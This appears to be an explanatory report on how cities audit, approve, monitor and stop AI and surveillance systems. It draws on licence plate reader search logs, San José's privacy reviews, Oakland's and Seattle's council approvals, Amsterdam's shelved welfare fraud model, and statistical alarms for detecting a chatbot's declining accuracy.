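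Since late April 2025, Austin's officers have had to choose a reason for each search from a list. Flock introduced a compulsory list of offences more widely in December 2025. A list is easier to analyse than free text, in which "warrant" might mean a judge's warrant or an administrative one from a federal immigration agency. But an officer can pick a false reason as easily as type one. A case number is better evidence because the overseer can check that the case exists and involves the car that was searched for. Case numbers are less useful for searches by other cities because Californian agencies do not share a case system.

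Atlanta's police reviewed their own Flock searches on the mayor's orders and found that 99.93 per cent complied with policy and training, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). If the reviewers relied on the reasons officers gave for their searches, that figure could include searches with false reasons. The department has since introduced monthly audits and refresher training.

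Patterns in search records can expose misuse even when the stated reason for a search looks fine. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a former officer with using plate readers to track someone he was dating and that person's ex. An overseer could look for an officer who searches the same plate repeatedly or searches while off duty. Milwaukee's police now check for "outlier uses" every month. FOX6 News saw 24 from April 2026, and several had good explanations, such as the search for a car used to abduct a five-year-old. Lewbel, the Flock spokesperson, said there had been fewer than 15 misuse cases nationwide among 140,000 users. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that dozens of officers in Georgia alone had been fired or arrested in recent months over alleged misuse, so the company's count was soon out of date, if it was ever accurate.

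### How many searches to check

Reading every entry by hand is impractical in a large log, so overseers often check a random sample. If a share *p* of all searches is improper, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one improper search is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 299, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the share one wants to detect:

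| Share of searches that are improper | Random searches needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.33%, as in Menlo Park | About 910 |
| 0.005%, as in San Francisco | About 59,900 |

*Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026) reports that police in Lincoln, California, checked 15 randomly chosen searches in their half-yearly audit. All 15 served a legitimate purpose, though two lacked a case number. If 1 per cent of the department's searches were improper, a sample of 15 would have only a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

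The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every improper search in the sample. If false reasons hide half of them, the reviewer has to check about 600 searches instead of 299. A clean sample of 299 means that the improper share is probably below 1 per cent, not that every search was proper. For violations as rare as San Francisco's, the overseer should search the whole log by computer for agency names and unusual patterns, and use the random sample to find problems nobody thought to look for.

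The sample also has to include searches by outside agencies. Residents of Elk Grove, California, obtained logs of more than 8 million searches made since 2021 and calculated that the city's own officers had made only about 3 per cent of them, according to CBS News' *Audit raises questions over who is accessing Elk Grove license plate camera*. Those residents want the cameras removed, but Menlo Park's official figures show an even smaller share for local officers, who made 377 searches in one quarter while other agencies made 122,450. Menlo Park now audits its own and other agencies' searches every quarter. It also revoked its agreements with all 242 outside agencies in July 2026, and by late August only five had signed the new terms.

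Many police departments still audit themselves. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury rated the audits of seven local police agencies as strong, four as partial and two as weak, and four agencies supplied no audit reports. Redwood City's audits were among those rated strong. Nine days after the grand jury published its report, the city's police chief disclosed that wrong settings had let unauthorised agencies and Flock employees search the city's data at least 99 times in two years, The Almanac reports. Neither the police nor Flock could determine whether those searches had returned any pictures.

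Flock Safety welcomed the grand jury's report in *Independent Grand Jury Report Highlights Flock's Commitment to Responsible ALPR* (2026), stressing its praise for the company's safeguards. The grand jury credited Flock with removing nationwide sharing for California agencies in March 2025 and with adding, in April 2026, a tool that flags unusual activity. But it concluded that the software cannot stop an officer from searching on somebody else's behalf.

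Outside auditors can have conflicts of interest. Palo Alto planned to have its city auditor examine its Flock cameras, but the consulting firm that serves as city auditor, Baker Tilly, also has Flock as a client. The firm withdrew, and the council turned to the city's independent police auditor, the Mountain View Voice reports. The police also began publishing both monthly logs, so residents can look for problems without waiting for an auditor.

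### How long to keep the log

Minnesota requires an independent audit of police plate readers every two years. Minneapolis's city auditors had direct access to the software and concluded that the police complied with state law in 2023 and 2024 (City of Minneapolis, *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report*, 2026). They presented the audit in February 2026, when the oldest records were more than three years old.

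The European Union's AI Act sets a much shorter minimum of six months for high-risk systems, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which here would usually be the city department, to keep the logs under its control for at least that long and for a period that suits the system's purpose. This duty may not cover logs that only the vendor holds, so the city also needs a right to them in its contract.

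Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the city and the provider monitor the system. The article specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a street. Those records must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require the reason for the search, which was the most useful field in the American audits. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027.

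To protect drivers' privacy, a city can quickly delete the pictures of passing cars and still keep the record of who searched them. Austin deletes its license plate scans after seven days. The police at first failed to save anonymous totals before the deletion, so the city's auditors could not verify an estimate of 75 million scans. The police later arranged to receive the data every week. A city that is audited every two years should probably keep its search log for at least three years and strictly limit who may read it, because the log also shows whose cars the police were looking for.

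## Approval before launch, monitoring and the power to stop

Tests and logs protect residents only if someone can act on the results. Cities differ in who outside the operating team can refuse a system before launch, attach conditions to it or end it later. San José relies mainly on a privacy office inside its administration. Oakland and Seattle require the elected council to vote on surveillance technology.

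### San José's privacy office

A review in San José begins when a department asks to buy a product that uses AI, or when a vendor releases a new version of one. According to the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), purchasing staff watch for words such as "personalized" and "adaptive" in the vendor's marketing. The city's digital privacy officer then estimates the risk from the severity of the possible harm and whether the people affected can opt out. When in doubt, the officer is supposed to choose the higher risk level. A licence plate reader must go through the full review, but a tool that matches residents to appointment slots can skip it.

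In a full review, the vendor completes the fact sheet and the department fills in an impact assessment. The department has to explain how the city can test the system, who has the authority to stop it and how the service would continue without it. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then approve or reject the system. The chief information officer, who heads the IT department, can also send a case to a council committee. (Digital Government Hub's *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* (2025) describes a newer edition, so some details may have changed.)

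The answers San José has published vary in quality. For software that gives buses priority at traffic lights, the transport department explained that staff could turn it off and buses would wait at the lights as before. For the Google tool that translates helpline messages, the answer was only that staff would correct wrong translations, which doesn't help if the whole tool fails. The privacy office approved the tool anyway. Both belong to the IT department, so the office was reviewing its own department's system.

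The office does refuse things, however. City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* lists four proposals that it rejected under the city's privacy policy:

- Ten light poles with cameras, because the system handled video insecurely.
- Bands to track schoolchildren's health and location, for which the vendor had offered to pay the city $10,000.
- Cameras to identify and follow homeless people.
- A shared database that would have let other police agencies search San José's licence plate records without the city's approval.

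The database is the most instructive case because the city kept the plate readers but refused one feature that would have exposed it to the kind of outside searches other Californian cities later found in their logs. But all four proposals came from vendors. An office inside the administration probably finds it harder to refuse a project that a department head wants, and the list, which is not exhaustive, includes no such refusal.

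San José's council approved the rules for the plate readers in September 2022, after the city consulted about 100 community organisations. In March 2026 the council cut the storage period from one year to 30 days and barred the cameras from recording vehicles at places of worship and reproductive health clinics, according to CBS News' *San Jose police changes its automated license plate reader policy*. The police proposed the changes while the city was facing a lawsuit over warrantless searches. *San Jose restricts use of license plate readers* reports that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups suing, welcomed the changes but still wanted a warrant for every outside search.

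San José's routine check after approval is an annual report of one or two pages that the department writes about its own system. Such a report can show that the system is still useful, but the department has little reason to ask whether the city should keep the data for less time.

### Oakland and Seattle

An Oakland department that wants a new surveillance technology must write a policy for its use, get a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission and then win the city council's approval. It must also report on the technology every year. The commission is made up of civilians, with one seat for each of the seven council districts, one for the council as a whole and one for the mayor. Two seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

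That autumn, the police sought a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock for 290 plate readers, 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and links to privately owned cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October. Two commissioners then resigned over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, according to Local News Matters. A council committee split 2–2, and many people expected an amended plan to return to it, but another committee sent the plan to the full council, which approved it 7–1 in December. Local News Matters reports that councillors added safeguards against sharing data with other states and required five independent audits during the contract.

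Eight months later, nobody had signed the contract. In the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local observer of the council said the police had confirmed this. He said the city was probably still using Flock under an agreement with the state highway patrol. If he is right, the police have kept the plate readers, but the five audits, which depend on the new contract, may not have begun.

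The commission was more favourable to the plate readers in June 2026, when the five commissioners present unanimously endorsed the police's annual report on them. They found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the police safeguarded civil liberties. Four weeks later, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July included a report on allegations that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center had gained unauthorised access to Flock data. San Francisco's police had found improper searches by the same centre in May, so the commissioners could have asked about them before voting.

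At the June meeting, the commission made the same finding about drones, infrared cameras, live video transmitters and a violence-prevention database. The draft minutes record no discussion of any of them. The commissioners may have read the reports carefully beforehand, but the identical wording doesn't show what convinced them. They also recommended that the police crime lab remain exempt from reporting by race, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the lab's work affects some groups more than others.

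Seattle separates approval from later review more clearly. Before a department acquires surveillance technology, it must submit an impact report that includes public comments and a civil liberties assessment by a community working group, and the council must pass an ordinance. The city auditor then reviews most departments' use of the technology each year, and the inspector general for public safety reviews the police's use. These reviewers don't have to defend the original decision because they didn't make it. The rules don't apply to some devices, such as police body cameras and cameras that only record traffic violations.

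| | San José | Oakland | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Purchase or new version of a product that uses AI | New surveillance technology | New surveillance technology |
| Evidence | Vendor's fact sheet and department's impact assessment | Use policy and the commission's recommendation | Impact report, public comments and civil liberties assessment |
| Who decides | Privacy officer and cybersecurity office, sometimes the council | Council | Council |
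| Later review | Department's annual report | Department's annual report, which the commission examines | Annual reviews by the auditor and the inspector general |
| Refusal or exemption | Four recorded refusals | Commission's refusal, which the council overrode; crime lab exempt from reporting by race | Body cameras and some traffic cameras exempt |

The ordinances give the decision to politicians whom residents can vote out, but cover only surveillance, so they would not normally apply to a chatbot that misinforms tenants. San José's review covers more systems but leaves most decisions with officials.

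### The AI Act's rights assessment

European cities will have to write a similar assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The city must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how residents can complain.

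The city must notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's result but does not need the authority's approval. It can therefore write down a serious risk, describe a weak remedy and launch the system. An outside authority can still question the assessment later. In similar cases, the city may rely on an earlier assessment but must update any part that is no longer accurate.

Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure systems, including safety components in road traffic and water supply, from the assessment. A welfare model would probably need it, since the Act's high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits.

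### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam did much more than Article 27 will require. While Rotterdam was giving up its welfare model, Amsterdam was developing one to find applications that might contain mistakes. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of the files it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It could then judge the model against these goals and against the old process.

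Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 characteristics of an applicant. It left out gender, nationality and ethnic background, although the designers knew that other characteristics could act as proxies for these. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type that lets people see how each characteristic changes the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

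The city also took advice from outside experts and presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that represents people on benefits. The council opposed the plan, partly because it objected to scoring applicants for suspicion at all, and no improvement to the model could have resolved that objection. The Pulitzer Center's account of the experiment, a republished magazine article, covers this dispute. The city went ahead anyway, so the people with most at stake could give advice but had no power to stop the plan.

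The developers trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those files carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model may have learned the caseworkers' prejudices.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the files it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model treated Dutch citizens and other applicants differently:

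| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share". It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, but it makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does, which counts only applicants who did not merit investigation. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure and 70 per cent more likely by the false positive rate. The figures imply that only about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants did not merit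 investigation, compared with 53 per cent of the Dutch, so a smaller share of them could be wrongly flagged.

To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past file counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 files from non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 from Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". If each of the 60 labelled non-Western files counts as 0.83 of a file and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the labelled and unlabelled files each add up to about 50. Weights of 1.11 and 0.91 do the same for the Western files. The label is then equally common in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of a problem.

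This worked on the old applications. The original model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as others, and the new one wrongly flagged both groups about equally. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and other applicants. The city had corrected only for nationality, and full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other people, now faced an even larger gap.

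From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all new applications, with real consequences. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. The city had wanted fewer investigations but carried out more than before, and it was hardly any more likely to find a problem in a file. In late November 2023, it announced that it would shelve the project.

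The city says it found bias, corrected it, saw bias return in the opposite direction and stopped. Lighthouse Reports accepts this account but criticises the focus on a single measure and on nationality. It also thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off, which was probably too low for ordinary applicants because the training data contained so many suspicious files. The new bias was harder to explain.

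Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. If a pilot wrongly flagged 122 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, women would be wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. A longer pilot would have given better evidence, but it would have exposed more applicants to wrongful flags. It would have been better to leave a random half of the applications with caseworkers. The model replaced the caseworkers completely, so nobody could compare their decisions with the model's over the same period.

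The caseworkers were also biased. They had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others, so ending the model returned applicants to a biased process. Still, the city was probably right to stop, since the model had not achieved its main purpose and the caseworkers were no worse at finding problem files.

The city made the decision itself, so the case shows that an operator can stop a project it has invested in, but not that an outsider could have forced it to. Outsiders could check the results afterwards because the city immediately gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents and ran the newsroom's tests on the real data. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

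### An alarm that catches slow decline

A system that passes its review can get worse later, for instance after the vendor updates the model. To notice this, someone has to regularly check a random sample of cases and decide in advance which results should raise an alarm.

Suppose a chatbot normally gets 8 per cent of its answers wrong, and reviewers mark 200 random answers a week. They will find 16 errors on average, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation measures how much the error rate typically varies:

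√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 0.0192, or 1.92 percentage points

A common rule is to raise the alarm when the rate is more than three standard deviations above normal:

8 + 3 × 1.92 = 13.8 per cent

In a sample of 200, that means 28 or more errors. If the chatbot has not changed, chance alone will set off this alarm about once in seven years.

The rule catches a sudden collapse but is slow to catch a moderate decline. If the true error rate rises to 12 per cent, reviewers will find 24 errors in an average week, and the alarm will go off only about once every four or five weeks. If it rises to 10 per cent, the alarm will go off about once every 23 weeks.

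A cumulative test adds up small excesses from week to week. One version keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

new total = old total + errors this week − 18

Eighteen is halfway between the 16 errors in a normal week and the 20 that reviewers would expect at a 10 per cent error rate. The total tends to fall in a normal week and rise in a bad one. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 18.

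| Week | Errors in 200 answers | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | +1 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | +7 | 12 |
| 4 | 21 | +3 | 15 |
| 5 | 26 | +8 | 23 (alarm) |

None of these weeks reaches 28 errors, so the weekly limit would have missed the decline. The cumulative test helps most when the decline is small:

| True error rate | Average wait with the weekly limit | Average wait with the running total |
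|---|---|---|
| 8% (false alarm) | About 360 weeks | About 500 weeks |
| 10% | 23 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| 12% | 4 to 5 weeks | 3 to 4 weeks |

A city can use both rules together, though it will get slightly more false alarms. Marking 200 answers a week at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, so a small city may prefer to take the sample monthly and wait longer for a warning.

The operator should not be free to change the normal rate. If it recalculates that rate every month from recent results, a chatbot whose rate rises from 8 to 9 to 10 per cent may never set off an alarm. The normal rate should come from the test on which the city based its approval, and the overseer should receive the weekly counts at the same time as the operator.

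Keeping a separate count for each group would catch a change like the new gap between women and men in Amsterdam's pilot. But each extra count adds false alarms. If there were five groups and each count gave a false alarm about once in ten years, the reviewers would get one roughly every two years, which seems tolerable.

An alarm should normally lead to an investigation before anyone stops the system, since the questions may have become harder after a change in the law. Dangerous errors, such as telling a tenant to ignore an eviction notice, need a faster response that doesn't wait for a statistical limit to be reached.

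### Who can stop a system

If an investigation confirms the problem, someone needs the power to stop the system. There are four common ways to do so:

| Power | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding stop order | An official or authority orders the operator to switch the system off | Someone may be able to grant exceptions |
| Withheld funding | The council refuses to pay for the system | Slow, and useless against free tools |
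| Council action | The council withdraws permission or rejects a contract | Needs a majority, and contracts may outlast the vote |
| Published recommendation | The overseer calls for the system to end | Nobody has to obey |

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires the city to halt an AI system if staff or the privacy officer decide that it no longer brings a positive outcome. But the chief information officer can grant an exception, or approve a gradual phase-out if a sudden stop would disrupt services. The phase-out is sensible, but the exception is more worrying because the chief information officer also appoints the privacy officer and heads a department that runs AI systems.

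San Diego's city council reviews the police's surveillance technology every year. In December 2025, it approved all 54 policies for using that technology, including the one for license plate readers, which passed 5 to 3. The police chief had admitted that outside agencies had gained access to the plate data, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The next budget kept about $2 million for the readers because opponents were one vote short of a majority, as KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) reports.

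In November 2026, news broke that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having a relationship. The police denied any misuse. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had defended the readers in October, now promised not to veto a decision to end their use. KPBS's *San Diego City Council could cancel Flock contract following alleged SDPD misuse* (2026) quotes him saying "safeguards alone are not enough". Four days after the news, the council unanimously withdrew its authorisation.

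The yearly review gave the council a ready way to act, and the council president brought it forward by several weeks. But the same review had changed nothing a year earlier, when councillors already knew about the outside access, and enough votes changed only after a scandal. According to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026), the cameras will stay on their poles until the city and Flock agree on removing them, because they are tied to a streetlight contract with another company. An overseer could check the search log to make sure nobody uses them in the meantime.

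A city can refuse a system more easily when its contract runs out. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Albany, a small Californian city, rejected a new license plate reader contract three days before its existing one with Flock ended. A council can also refuse only part of a proposal. KTVU's *Berkeley renews Flock but blocks significant expansion of network* reports that Berkeley kept its existing cameras for another year, for $200,000, but turned down drones, more fixed cameras and investigative software.

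The power to make recommendations is the easiest one to give an overseer, but it is also the easiest for a city to ignore. Oakland's council overrode its commission within about two months, and New York City has still not finished acting on the State Comptroller's advice from 2023. Recommendations can still influence the details. Oakland's councillors added the five audits after the commission raised its concerns, but it is unclear whether those concerns were the reason.

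A reasonable compromise would let an independent overseer suspend a system for, say, 30 days if there is evidence of serious harm. The council would then have to confirm or lift the suspension. The overseer could act without waiting for the next budget or yearly review, and elected politicians would still make the final decision. The city would need a way to provide the service in the meantime, so every review should include San José's question about continuing without the system.

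### Do extra controls delay useful services?

Stephen Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, argues in Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability* that too much control makes city government rigid. He recalls that residents wanted longer walk signals so that older people could cross a wide street safely, but a traffic manual did not allow it. He would give frontline workers more discretion and use AI to record each decision so that supervisors can spot suspicious patterns.

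This is a strong argument against requiring permission for every small decision, but a weaker one against testing a system once before it influences thousands of decisions. Goldsmith's proposal also depends on good records, strong human oversight and a way for residents to challenge decisions, so he is arguing more for later checks on AI than for fewer.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much harm a bad system could do before anyone stops it. Suppose a welfare score would spare residents 20 needless investigations a month if it works, but cause 60 extra ones a month if it does not, and that without a review the city would take a year to notice. A six-week review costs residents 30 needless investigations if the score is good (20 × 1.5) and prevents 720 if it is bad (60 × 12). If the review always finds the fault, it is worthwhile when the chance of a bad score is above 4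 per cent:

30 / (30 + 720) = 0.04

If the review finds only half of the bad scores, the threshold rises to about 8 per cent. After Rotterdam and Amsterdam, few people would put the chance of a bad welfare score that low. San José is right to let low-risk tools skip the review. If a tool that suggests appointment slots makes a mistake, it does little damage and staff notice it quickly, so a long review would probably do more harm than good.

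Oversight also isn't always the main cause of delay. In Oakland, the council approved the new cameras less than three months after the commission's vote, but the contract then went unsigned for at least eight months, which was not the commission's fault. A city can also test a system without delaying any service by running the model in the background while caseworkers continue as usual, as Amsterdam did before its pilot.

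Stopping a system that already works has more visible downsides. Richmond, California, switched off its license plate readers in December 2025 as a precaution, and in March 2026 its council voted 4–3 to extend the contract to the end of the year. KTVU's *Richmond votes to extend Flock cameras amid privacy concerns* (2026) reports that supporters said the shutdown had hampered investigations. One councillor said the police had been unable to help a trafficked teenager who was in the city for a couple of hours.

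Such cases deserve serious attention, although nobody can know whether the cameras would have found her in time. Richmond could learn more by comparing the number of car thefts and violent crimes its police solved during the shutdown with the numbers from the months before and after, and from similar cities whose cameras stayed on.
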